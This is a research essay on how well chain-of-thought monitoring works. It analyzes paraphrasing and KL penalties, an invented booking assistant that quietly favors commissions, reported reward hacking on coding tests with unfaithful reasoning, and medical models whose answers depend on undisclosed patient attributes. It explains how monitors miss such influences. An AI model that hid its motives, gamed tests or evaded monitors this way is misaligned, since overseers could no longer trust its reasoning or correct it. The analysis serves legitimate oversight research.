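Even a perfect paraphraser would preserve hidden information that a model passes to itself through what it chooses to say, rather than how it says it, because paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Roger worries more about this possibility than about codes in the wording, although he guesses that current models do equally little of either.

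A paraphraser could remove such information only by changing the content, and then it might also remove steps that the model needs. The csc 330° example is a mild case of this, since the paraphraser turned a pause for checking into a false statement.

The paraphrase test therefore checks whether the reasoning a model needs for its answers is in the meaning of the text. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MATH, the evidence suggests that most of it is, which is useful to an overseer who wants to follow how the model reached its answer. The test doesn't establish that the text is complete, because a computation that the model never put into words is missing from both the original and the paraphrase.

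## A worked example: one unwritten decision under paraphrasing and divergence penalties

A divergence penalty, unlike paraphrasing, could affect a computation the model never wrote down, because the penalty can cover the answer as well as the reasoning. The size of this effect depends on what the penalty compares, and developers have used two kinds of comparison.

### Drift from a reference model

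*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of how developers implement the KL penalty, describes training as maximizing

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the KL divergence between two distributions P and Q as

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ],

with the sum running over all outcomes x. It is zero when P and Q are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

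Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate the divergence from sampled responses by adding up the log ratios of their tokens. Some algorithms, such as PPO, subtract the estimate from the reward. Each token then earns

task score − β × log [ probability under the trained model / probability under the reference ].

The task score usually arrives only at the last token, as another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points out, while the penalty applies to every token of the reasoning. GRPO, an algorithm that many developers use for reasoning models, puts the penalty into the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) instead of the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that the plain log ratio has an average gradient of zero when used as a penalty in the loss, so it doesn't hold the model near the reference.

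It is unclear how many leading models are trained with such a penalty. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that developers often dropped it for reasoning models so that the models would learn faster. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), most openly described training pipelines, including those of DeepSeek and Kimi, have a KL penalty or an equivalent. Companies with closed models have not said whether they use one.

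### Changes in the answer after rewording

A consistency penalty compares a model's answers before and after rewording. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied one to yes-or-no questions about medical images. When the researchers penalized only the divergence between the model's answers to a question and its paraphrase, the model learned to give the same answer to every question. They had to add a term that rewarded correct answers.

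*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards similar responses to reworded queries and can omit the accuracy term from the reward for open-ended questions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on four versions of each logic problem. Comparing responses across all four versions during training, instead of within each one, changed answer consistency by less than a percentage point. Changing only the random seed changed it by 1.3 to 2.8 points.

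All three reworded the question rather than the CoT. There seems to be no published training run that rewords a model's own CoT and penalizes any resulting change in its answer. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) comes closer, because it keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the answer options and rewards the model for choosing the same answer again. The researchers had found that ordinary reinforcement learning made answers more accurate but less consistent with the CoT.

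### Measured effects on legibility and faithfulness

Little evidence exists on how KL penalties affect written reasoning, and the most direct result is unfavorable. In June 2026, Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of UK AISI reported training models with reinforcement learning in a flawed coding environment. The instructions described three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem and told the model not to use them. The problems were so hard that the model solved fewer than 2% of them honestly, and it learned to cheat.

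The CoT was less likely to mention the cheating with a KL penalty. In three pairs of runs with Olmo-3-32b, an open model, the CoT was consistently less faithful with the penalty than without it. Qwen-2.5-32b, which the team tested with only one seed, cheated with unfaithful reasoning about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it. The penalty was small (β = 0.02) and made up only 2–3% of the total loss.

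The researchers think these cheats are simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, so describing them earns no reward. The reference model rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty removes such sentences from the CoT while the rewarded cheating remains. If a cheat took real reasoning to find, they expect the reward to keep that reasoning in the text despite the penalty.

Two changes to the training support this account. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning, and adding a small explicit penalty for unfaithfulness nearly eliminated it. The half that remained after the first change suggests that pressure on the reasoning tokens is only part of the explanation. Models that cheated with faithful reasoning also scored about three times as high on tests of other misaligned behavior, so a more readable CoT was not a sign of better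 behavior overall.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes that a reward on the CoT harms monitoring if the text that earns it cannot also describe the computation that earns the reward for the answer. For example, a length penalty led a model that was tracking coin flips to use ambiguous abbreviations. UK AISI argues that a KL penalty can act as such a reward even when a developer has not explicitly rewarded the CoT.

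The evidence on legibility is weaker. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training two small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, with β between −0.1 and 0.1. A negative β rewards the model for moving away from the reference. Models trained this way often solved the problem in readable English and then added hundreds of meaningless symbols, the easiest way to increase the divergence. When sampling during training was less random, they often stayed readable throughout. Rewarding drift therefore did not produce useful encoded reasoning in these small models, but the runs did not test whether penalizing drift keeps a large model readable.

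### A constructed example: the commission

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The booking assistant from earlier has to choose between tickets A and B. It works out both fares in a long CoT, which it needs because the calculation doesn't fit into one forward pass. The fares are close. Before reinforcement learning, the assistant chose A in 40% of such cases and B in 60%, whether or not A's operator paid a commission.

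Training then rewards sales that earn a commission. When A earns a commission, the assistant now chooses it 60% of the time. This preference takes effect only in the forward pass that produces the answer. Training does not change the probability of any possible CoT.

The total KL divergence is the divergence of the CoT plus the average divergence of the answer given the CoT. The first part is zero. The second is

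0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6) = 0.243 − 0.162 = 0.081 nats.

In a single sampled response, the answer adds 0.405 nats when the assistant chooses A and subtracts 0.405 nats when it chooses B.

With β = 0.02, as in the UK AISI experiments, the average penalty is 0.0016 on a scale where a fully successful response earns 1. If choosing A earns an extra reward δ, the assistant does best when its log odds of choosing A exceed the reference's by δ/β. Moving from 40% to 60% raises the log odds by log(9/4) = 0.81, so an extra reward of only 0.81 × 0.02 = 0.016 is enough to produce the shift. If a commission is worth a full point, the developer would need a β of about 1.2, some 60 times as large, to limit the assistant to the same shift. A penalty that strong on every token would also prevent much of the learning the developer wants.

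A longer CoT makes the answer an even smaller share of the total divergence. If ordinary training shifts 5,000 reasoning tokens by an average of 0.01 nats each, the sum is 50 nats, more than 600 times the divergence from the commission. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* finds the same imbalance within the reasoning, where a passage of 100 to 500 tokens accounts for about two orders of magnitude more of the penalty than the one-token decision to stop or try again.

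Suppose the assistant could also disclose its motive by writing "Operator A pays a higher commission, so I'll choose A." If the reference writes a sentence like this in one CoT out of 1,000, always writing it produces a divergence of at least log(1,000) = 6.9 nats. That is about 85 times the divergence from acting on the preference. The assistant doesn't need the sentence to make the choice, so it gets a higher reward by leaving it out. UK AISI researchers observed this pattern.

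The penalty also depends on what the reference already does. If the model had picked up a 60% preference for commissions before this stage of training, the reference would share it and the divergence would be zero.

Rewording the CoT doesn't help either. A competent paraphraser preserves the two fares, and the prompt still contains the commission, so the assistant still chooses A 60% of the time. Deleting the CoT would lower the assistant's accuracy on fares. An overseer who ran both tests would correctly conclude that the assistant needs its written reasoning and uses the meaning of the text, but would not detect the commission's influence from either result.

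### What a consistency penalty rewards

Suppose a developer adds a penalty for any change in the answer after rewording:

KL( answer given the original CoT ‖ answer given the reworded CoT ).

Four hypothetical assistants would incur these penalties:

| Assistant | Chooses A with the original CoT | Chooses A with the reworded CoT | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fares and ignores the commission | 40% | 40% | 0 |
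| Uses the fares and favors the commission | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Ignores its CoT and always chooses A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Relies on a step that the paraphraser garbles | 90% | 80% | 0.037 |

The penalty affects only an assistant that relies on its CoT. Such an assistant can reduce the penalty by learning to cope with poor paraphrases, or by relying less on the CoT and more on what it can work out in one pass. Developers want the first outcome, but the penalty does not favor it over the second.

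When a task requires a CoT, an assistant that stopped using it would get the fares wrong, and the reward for correct answers would counteract the penalty. That reward provides no such protection when the model can do the task without writing, so consistency training could teach it to write reasoning that doesn't affect its answer. The medical model that settled on a single answer is an extreme case of the same problem, though the researchers there reworded questions rather than reasoning.

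Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, trained for the opposite property. They broke a step in the model's reasoning, such as by changing a minus sign to a plus, and rewarded the model when its answer changed. In one example, they changed 20 − 8 to 20 + 8. An ordinary model still answered 12, while the trained model answered 28. On GSM8K, the share of correct answers that changed when the reasoning was broken rose from 22% to 85%, and accuracy fell by less than a point. These are the researchers' own results. A model that follows a broken step may also be less likely to notice its own mistakes.

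This training would counteract the tendency to ignore the CoT, but the assistant that favors commissions could still do well at it. If someone edits the fares in the CoT so that A looks much more expensive, that assistant might drop from choosing A 60% of the time to 10%, while an assistant without the preference might drop from 40% to 5%. Both assistants' choices depend strongly on the text, but the first assistant's choices also depend on its preference for commissions.

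### Four kinds of computation under both defenses

The table compares two methods, rewording the CoT and applying a KL penalty against a reference model. Most entries are deductions from how the methods work and have not been tested side by side.

| Kind of computation | Rewording the CoT | KL penalty against a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Serial steps in plain words | Keeps them, if the paraphraser is competent | Discourages changes of vocabulary, but also longer reasoning |
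| Information in the exact wording | Removes most of it, unless the code survives | Charges a small amount for each hidden bit |
| Parallel work at uninformative tokens | Leaves it mostly intact if the length stays the same | Discourages dots, but hardly affects ordinary prose |
| A decision in one forward pass | No effect | Almost no effect on the decision, and may discourage disclosure |

Both defenses work best when a model needs its written steps. Even then, the divergence penalty tends to favor shorter chains of thought because it adds up over tokens, as *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) points out. The researchers subtracted a small offset from the penalty to compensate. Without one, a model might do more of its work without writing it down, to the extent that its layers allow.

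The formula also gives the penalty for encoding information in the wording. Suppose the reference is equally likely to begin with any of eight polite phrases, and the trained model always picks the one that stands for its hidden result. The choice conveys three bits and adds log 8 = 2.1 nats of divergence, which lowers the reward by 0.04 at β = 0.02. If the reference's choice of phrase already happens to depend on the result, the model only has to learn to read the code, and the penalty is zero.

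Rewording is the better defense here, but its timing matters. Schulz suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only in deployment, so the model has no chance to learn codes that get past it. If adding it doesn't lower performance, that is some evidence against encoded reasoning. If training without a paraphraser produces a code, developers could train with one paraphraser and deploy a very different one.

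The penalty on filler tokens depends largely on the form of the filler. If the reference gives a first dot a probability of 0.001, always writing it adds a penalty of 6.9 nats. The reference may well give later dots a much higher probability. If it gives each one 0.9, another 49 dots add only about 5.2 nats. At β = 0.02, the whole row reduces reward by 0.24, more than the 0.11 that Claude Opus 4.5's 11-point gain from counting numbers would add. A model could instead restate the customer's request at length. If the reference already does this in 30% of its replies, always doing it adds a penalty of 1.2 nats, or about 0.024 in reward, plus the penalty for any drift in the wording.

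A paraphrase that cuts 100 tokens of padding to 20 removes 80 positions at which the model can compute, while one of the same length removes none. The order of the tokens can also matter. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, animal names gave Qwen3-235B an advantage in counting variables. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers preserved most of that advantage, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. A paraphraser that changed the first few sentences might therefore disrupt the computation even without shortening the text.

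Neither paraphrasing nor a divergence penalty can directly remove a decision that the model can make in one forward pass, such as comparing two commissions. The model would have to write the preference down only if acting on it took more serial steps than one pass allows.

### What an overseer can learn from the text

Suppose an overseer knows that an assistant is one of two versions, one that favors commissions and one that ignores them, and considers each equally likely. Both versions produce the same distribution of CoTs. Any score that a monitor, a paraphraser or a comparison with the reference computes from the CoT alone therefore has the same distribution for both, so it cannot help the overseer tell them apart. A more capable monitor would not help either, because the CoT contains no information about which version wrote it.

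A single answer adds a little information, but comparing many bookings is much more effective. When A pays a commission and the assistant chooses it, the probability that the assistant favors commissions rises from 50% to 60%. Across many bookings, the overseer should see the assistant choose A about 60 times in 100 when A pays a commission, and about 40 times in 100 otherwise identical bookings when it doesn't. Chance would typically shift this difference of 20 by about 7. The test needs no access to activations, but the overseer has to think of commissions first and then change the prompt. It also doesn't explain individual bookings. Of the 60 customers who got ticket A when it paid a commission, about 40 would have got it anyway, and nothing in the transcripts identifies the other 20.

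Developers can build such comparisons into training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for writing a CoT that helps a second model predict the first model's answers to changed inputs. In the example, mentioning the commission would improve those predictions if some of the changed inputs had no commission. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, creates the changed inputs by varying factors that the CoT called decisive. Such a test would have no basis for varying commissions if the assistant never mentioned them.

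In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe two routes from prompt to answer, one through the CoT and one around it. They call a CoT complete if, once we know the CoT, the prompt gives no further information about the answer. If half of all bookings involve a commission, the assistant's CoT is 0.02 nats short of complete, but it can still be necessary for the answer.

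During training, Jia and colleagues block the answer tokens from attending to the prompt, or block only the learning signal along that path. They report that models trained this way disclosed shortcuts and cheating more often. The method restricts the flow of information directly rather than operating on the text. But the CoT tokens can still attend to the prompt, so the commission could reach the answer through their activations even if it isn't mentioned in the text.

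The example is deliberately extreme in that the preference doesn't change the text at all. Models do leave real influences out of their reasoning, for instance in medical questions, but a preference would often change the text a little. The assistant might praise ticket A in 55% of its CoTs instead of 50%. That would add only 0.005 nats to the penalty, but a monitor could detect the difference over many bookings.

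### An experiment that would test these deductions

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides much of the method needed here. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, on 5,000 examples that used codebooks to replace numbers and key terms with other words. They also trained models to reason internally or to justify their answers afterwards. They then measured how the probability of the answer changed when they removed or reworded the CoT.

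Researchers could test the four-way comparison by training one model for each kind of computation. For the commission, they would train only the answer token and check that the distribution of CoTs stayed the same. They would then reword each model's CoT twice, once at the same length and once much shorter. If the deductions are right, both versions should damage the code, only the shorter one should substantially reduce the benefit of padding, and neither should affect the 20-point preference for the commission. If rewording did shrink that preference, the choice must have depended on the wording.

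In a second part, the researchers would continue training the model with a reward for commissions under four conditions: no KL penalty, a penalty on all tokens, a penalty on the answer only, and a consistency penalty on reworded CoTs. They would track how often the assistant chose A and how often it mentioned the commission. The penalty on all tokens should reduce mentions of the commission much more than choices of A. To see whether the consistency penalty teaches a model to ignore its reasoning, they would also have to break steps in the CoT, as Akter and colleagues did, on tasks the model can do without written reasoning and on tasks it can't.

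## Medical diagnosis: necessary reasoning that omits an influence

The booking assistant needed its CoT to calculate the fares, but it could apply its preference for commissions in a single forward pass. Experiments on medical diagnosis show that a monitor can also miss an influence that works through the written reasoning, even though such an influence has to affect the text.

Emmons and colleagues took a more optimistic view in 2025, arguing that language models struggle to evade monitors when they need their CoT. According to later papers, they argued that monitoring had failed in earlier studies because the models didn't need the CoT and may have used it only to justify answers they had already reached.

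### Why necessity should help a monitor

Korbak and colleagues give the strongest reason to expect this. Because of the token bottleneck, a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. They think many of the most severe risks, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying its weights to another computer, would take such a chain because they require planning ahead and avoiding detection.

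Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards only the final answer, so the CoT can contain intentions that training would penalize in the answer. Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

The argument works best when the long chain of reasoning is about what the monitor is looking for. A plan to sabotage a project consists largely of steps about sabotage. A diagnosis can also require a long chain, but few of its steps need to be about the patient's sex, even if that affects the result.

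### Necessary for what?

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the division into necessary and unnecessary CoTs with four levels. The levels depend on the monitored property, meaning what the overseer wants to predict. The paper follows Guan and colleagues in distinguishing three types of property: why a model gave an answer, which steps it took, and whether its output has some feature, such as cheating on a coding task.

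Their running example is a model that diagnoses patients from symptoms, laboratory values and personal details. The monitor has to determine whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need the CoT at all. | The case is easy enough to diagnose immediately. |
| 1 | The model needs the CoT to reach the answer. | It has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account in one forward pass. |
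| 2 | The model needs the CoT to process the monitored property. | Age subtly biases the necessary reasoning, so the model cannot apply its influence separately. |
| 3.m | Processing the property takes at least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it. | The model has to spend m passes in a row reasoning about age. |

A case that meets the condition for one level also meets the conditions for all lower levels. The booking assistant's commission is at Level 1.

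At Level 2, the model can process the property a little at a time over many passes used mainly for other things, or in a few isolated passes. Level 3.m rules out both. Even at Level 3.m, the model doesn't have to write about age, since it could produce unrelated tokens while processing it. Bürger and colleagues still expect a property to become monitorable once m is large enough, except in models trained directly on what their CoT looks like, models with strong control over their CoT and models whose reasoning is illegible.

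Cheating on a programming task can also fall at different levels. If a model needs a long CoT to realize that it can't solve the task honestly, but then just writes the expected test results into its code, that is Level 1, because the cheat itself takes no planning. A cheat that the model has to work out over many steps would be Level 3.m.

### How many answers depend on an attribute

To measure monitorability, Bürger and colleagues remove one attribute from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and compare how often the model gives the correct diagnosis. They use three probabilities:

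- p₁₁, with the attribute in the prompt and with a CoT
- p₀₁, without the attribute but with a CoT
- p₁₀, with the attribute but without a CoT

The difference p₁₁ − p₀₁ is the attribute's total effect. When it is positive, dividing it by p₁₁ gives

R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁,

a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the attribute influenced. Epidemiologists call the same quantity the excess fraction. The bound assumes that adding the attribute doesn't make the model more likely to reach the correct answer by routes that have nothing to do with it.

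The true share can be higher than R. Suppose a model always gives the right diagnosis when it sees a certain laboratory value, and half the time when it doesn't. R is then 0.5, but the model may have relied on the value every time it was available, even in cases it could have solved from other evidence.

If π is the share of correct answers whose CoT uses the attribute in its reasoning, the monitorability score is

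M₁ = π / R, up to a maximum of 1.

A score below 1 means that the CoTs use the attribute openly less often than it must have influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues calculate M₁ only if the total effect is above 0.08 and p₁₀ is below 0.01. The second condition means that the model almost never gives the correct answer immediately, so it probably needs the CoT. Without this second condition, they call the score M₀, which applies to Level 0.

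Take an invented case with p₁₁ = 0.60, p₀₁ = 0.45 and p₁₀ = 0.005. The total effect is 0.15, so

R = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25.

In 1,000 attempts with the attribute, the model is right 600 times, against 450 times without it. At least 150 of the 600 correct answers therefore owe something to the attribute. If the CoT uses the attribute in only 2% of correct answers, or 12 of the 600, then

M₁ = 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08.

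Even if all 12 were among the 150, the other 138 would have been influenced with no mention of it. If p₁₀ were 0.03, M₁ would be undefined, but M₀ would still be 0.08.

Nobody can tell from these figures which 150 answers the attribute influenced. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so removing a sentence can change an answer even when the attribute didn't influence it. The scores therefore describe many CoTs taken together and can't show that any one of them is misleading.

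### Four datasets and a judge

A suitable task must be hard to solve without a CoT and have many possible answers, so that the model rarely guesses right. Bürger and colleagues used three such datasets and added a familiar test with hints for comparison.

| Dataset | The model has to identify | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid Disease | One of 10 thyroid conditions | 22 details, such as age, sex, medication and laboratory values |
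| DDXPlus Medical | One of 48 illnesses in synthetic patients | Age, sex and the answers in a medical interview |
| Olympic Athletes | One of 14 sports | Eight details, such as height, weight and country |
| Hinted MCQA | The answer to a multiple-choice question | A hint, such as "I think the answer is A" |

The main results are for Qwen3-8B. The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B and two Google models, Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-31B. They drew up to 2,000 CoTs for each patient and condition, using half to decide whether an attribute's effect passed the threshold and the other half to calculate the score. If they had used the same CoTs for both, more attributes would have passed because their effect looked large by chance, and the scores would have been too low.

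An open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether each CoT left an attribute out, only mentioned it, or used it in the reasoning. Only use in the reasoning counted as disclosure, because Qwen3-8B often begins by restating the patient's details and then never refers to some of them again. The researchers counted borderline cases as disclosure, which makes failures harder to find. Their own labels matched the judge's 93% to 95% of the time on 30 CoTs with 498 labels. For every attribute that failed, they also checked ten CoTs in which the judge had found no use of it, and agreed with the judge each time.

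### Sex and the thyroxine query

On Thyroid Disease, two attributes had scores close to zero. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and "query on thyroxine", a flag in the patient's record, influenced at least 24%. Thyroxine is a hormone that the thyroid makes and that doctors also prescribe. The model needed the CoT to reach the diagnosis, but the CoT almost never used either attribute.

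On DDXPlus, scores for sex and age were also well below 1. Scores for two other attributes, a family history of anemia and the host city of the Olympic Games, were below 1, but chance could explain those results.

The 19% and 24% are averages over only the patients for whom the attribute had an effect of more than 8 percentage points, so they don't apply to all correct diagnoses. In one of the ten thyroid conditions, 13 of 50 patients met the criteria for sex and 14 met them for the thyroxine query.

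The experiment also measures the effect of including a piece of information, not the effect of changing its value. The researchers deleted the patient's sex rather than changing "male" to "female", so the result doesn't show that the model diagnoses men and women differently. In both published thyroid examples, the sentence they deleted about a thyroxine query says that the patient does not have one.

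Random sampling is unlikely to explain effects of this size. With 1,000 CoTs in each condition, an attribute with no effect would appear to have an 8-point effect less than once in 5,000 tests. Sensitivity to wording is harder to rule out, because deleting any sentence might shift a model's answers a little. The researchers address this by reporting an attribute only if more than five patients with the same diagnosis met the criteria. Deleting a medically irrelevant sentence from the same records would be a useful further control.

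In the hint test, some of the undisclosed hints in the two smallest models had a defined M₁, meaning the models gave the hinted answer after a CoT but almost never immediately. Bürger and colleagues see this as a challenge to the idea that models leave a hint undisclosed only when they had already settled on the answer before the CoT.

### The same thyroxine level, "normal" and "a bit low"

One published example shows how an attribute might affect the reasoning without being stated as a reason. The patient is a 61-year-old man with raised TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and a total thyroxine level of 114. The correct diagnosis is compensated hypothyroidism, in which TSH is high but thyroxine is still normal.

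With the full record, Qwen3-8B mentioned only once that the patient was male and called the thyroxine level normal. After much hesitation, it gave the correct diagnosis. When the record omitted the patient's sex, the model called the same level "a bit low" and diagnosed primary hypothyroidism, in which thyroxine is low.

This pair can't establish a cause, because the model went back and forth between the two diagnoses even with the full record, and it also called the level "a bit low" in the example without the patient's age. But if knowing the patient's sex regularly made the model more likely to call the level normal, the CoT would state every step leading to the diagnosis without showing that sex had affected one of them. Bürger and colleagues suggest a similar possible explanation, that a model might use different normal ranges for men and women without the CoT mentioning it. The attribute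 might also bias the reasoning in less definite ways, or the model might reason about it in its activations and leave it out of the text. They don't know which explanation is right.

### Adding the attribute at the last moment

The model could do all the difficult work in writing and then take the patient's sex into account in one pass at the end, as the booking assistant does with the commission. Bürger and colleagues tested for this as follows:

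1. They took CoTs that the model had written without the attribute in the prompt.
2. At 20 points in each CoT, they cut the reasoning off and made the model answer. They then found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed.
3. At that point, they put the attribute back into the prompt but kept the CoT and its key–value cache as they were.
4. They gave the model one forward pass to produce an answer, and measured how much the probability of the correct diagnosis had changed.

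The change is the attribute's direct effect. If the model normally takes the attribute into account at the last step, the direct effect should be about as large as the total effect. It was only about 7% as large for sex and 14% as large for the thyroxine query. With a total effect of 15 percentage points, as in the invented case, the direct effects would be about one point and two points, respectively.

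Most of the influence must therefore come while the model is still reasoning. Bürger and colleagues conclude that these failures are at least Level 2.

In a variant of the test, the researchers kept only the words of the CoT and let the model recompute its activations with the attribute visible. The attribute could then affect the internal processing of every word in the CoT, but the direct effect rose only to about 8% for sex and 22% for the thyroxine query. Most of the influence seems to depend on the model writing something different.

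This pattern suggests a diffuse influence, in which the attribute slightly shifts many steps about other things. But one or two brief decisions in the middle of the CoT could also produce it, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities. The result also depends on the chosen point. The direct effect was close to zero near the beginning and end of the CoT and higher in between. Once a model has settled on an answer, its text may favor that answer so strongly that one more fact makes little difference. The researchers chose the earliest such point to limit this problem.

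*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) provides some independent evidence that unmentioned influences can start early. It tracked how likely the model R1-14B was to give a misleading answer at each stage of CoTs that never mentioned the misleading cue. The probability typically reached 50% about a third of the way through when the cue was evidence, but only after about 70% of the CoT when the cue was an answer. The paper didn't compare these with CoTs written without a cue, so part of the later rise may reflect when the model normally commits to an answer.

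A diffuse influence that works through the text has to alter the distribution of CoTs, which the commission left unchanged. An overseer who compared many CoTs with and without the patient's sex might therefore notice that the model calls the same thyroxine level low more often in one group. Paraphrasing wouldn't remove the influence, because a good paraphrase of "a bit low" still means that the level is low. A divergence penalty wouldn't discourage it if the reference model has the same tendency.

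### Does the CoT have to mention every influence?

No CoT could list everything that affected an answer, so Bürger and colleagues require it to include only the key factors. They can't directly measure which factors are key, so they assume an attribute is key if it has a systematic effect that is not vanishingly small. They admit that this assumption could be wrong. An attribute might repeatedly tip close decisions without ever being a main reason for them.

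*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a related objection to tests that use hints, arguing that a CoT can leave out a hint without being unfaithful because a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step story. The thyroid example fits this objection fairly well. The model was split between two neighboring diagnoses, and a doctor in the same position might not list the patient's sex as a reason either.

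An overseer checking whether a diagnosis is medically sound may not need to know about a factor that changes the diagnosis only in close cases, but one checking for discrimination or a hidden commercial preference does, because such influences often act in close cases. The figures for sex and the thyroxine query show that these attributes had an effect the CoT didn't disclose, whether or not they count as key.

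The experiment has other limits:

- **The tasks are benign.** The model had no reason to hide the patient's sex, and nothing in the task required it to explain its use. A model planning sabotage might reveal more, because it needs more steps, or less, because it is trying not to be caught.
- **The largest model had 31 billion parameters.** The experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, which kept the researchers from testing larger models.
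- **The score doesn't penalize false disclosure.** A model that claimed to use every attribute would score perfectly, because the method can't identify answers that an attribute did not influence.
- **The test of necessity is fairly simple.** It takes the probability of the correct answer when the model must reply at once. Worked examples or filler can improve immediate answers, so some of these patients might not have required a CoT under better conditions.

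Even with these limits, one clear exception is enough to refute the claim that a necessary CoT is always monitorable. But the limits leave open how common such exceptions are in larger models and in cases of real misbehavior.

### Clues that take several steps to use

Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that Emmons and colleagues tested Level 3.m, where the model has to reason at length about what the monitor is looking for. If so, the two findings don't conflict. If a model has to work through a piece of information to use it, it will usually leave traces of that work, but there is no such work to detect when the information only influences its judgment of something else.

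In 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* reported an experiment that fits this explanation. The researchers gave three models mathematics problems too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. One clue was a software developer's note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model had to count the phrase's 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056.

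The researchers classified a clue as requiring a CoT if the model had at most a 1% chance of solving it immediately. In 21,272 runs with such clues, they found only three in which a model may have both hidden the steps and failed to mention the clue. They were monitoring whether the models used the clue, and the models couldn't use it without working it out.

The criterion was lenient in that a model passed if its reasoning showed the main steps, even if it falsely attributed them to another source. When METR required the reasoning to disclose that the model had used the clue, models did not do so reliably, even on complex clues. The prompt also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made disclosure more likely.

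Dhoot (2026), in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the work of Emmons and colleagues on 11 models from six families. Simple hints made models 3 to 38 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer without disclosing the hint. For hints that required calculation, the largest increase was 5 points. Dhoot points out that this could mean either that models are more open about complex hints or that they often can't work them out. If the second explanation is right, the smaller increase is less reassuring, because the complex hints had little influence to disclose.

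In Dhoot's tests, most of the models needed a CoT to decode hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. The models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they didn't need it to use a hint.

### Half the nudges still go unnoticed

The results are less reassuring when the influence is an incidental remark. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, like which flight to book. They added a detail that counted against the model's usual choice, such as criticism of the airline's labor practices. When the user told the model to act on the detail and conceal it, a monitor detected the influence in 62% of cases where the model switched. When the detail was a passing remark, the monitor detected it in 16%, even though it was told which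 detail to look for.

The gap suggests that tests in which models follow instructions to hide something can overstate how monitorable the models are. Guan and colleagues reported scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across their evaluations, on a scale that combines catching real cases with avoiding false alarms. On the same scale, the passing remarks about everyday choices scored 0.16. Guan and colleagues didn't measure whether the models needed their CoT, so we can't tell from their results how much of the monitorability was due to that need.

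Duzan and Cooper Stickland then made the remark harder to use. They replaced the statement that an airline had mistreated workers with a chain of facts: one company operated the airline, another did its ground handling, and so on, to a last company that had withheld overtime pay. The links were scattered through the prompt, and a similar accusation near the other option was not connected to it. The models could reliably connect the airline to the offense only with a CoT.

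For the remarks the researchers could rewrite this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini. Making reasoning necessary for the monitored property therefore helped a great deal, but the monitor still missed about half the switches overall.

Some of these misses may not be real failures. The researchers used cases in which a model made the same choice at least 80% of the time without the remark, so it could occasionally switch by chance, and the monitor would then be right to find no influence. They also checked that the models needed a CoT to trace the chain, but not that every switch resulted from tracing it. Until someone separates these cases, the 51% is a reason to doubt that a few necessary steps about a property are enough to reveal it, but it doesn't rule out that a long enough series would be.

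The number of steps that requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Chains of six links were long enough to make most of the models write out their reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed chains of 15.
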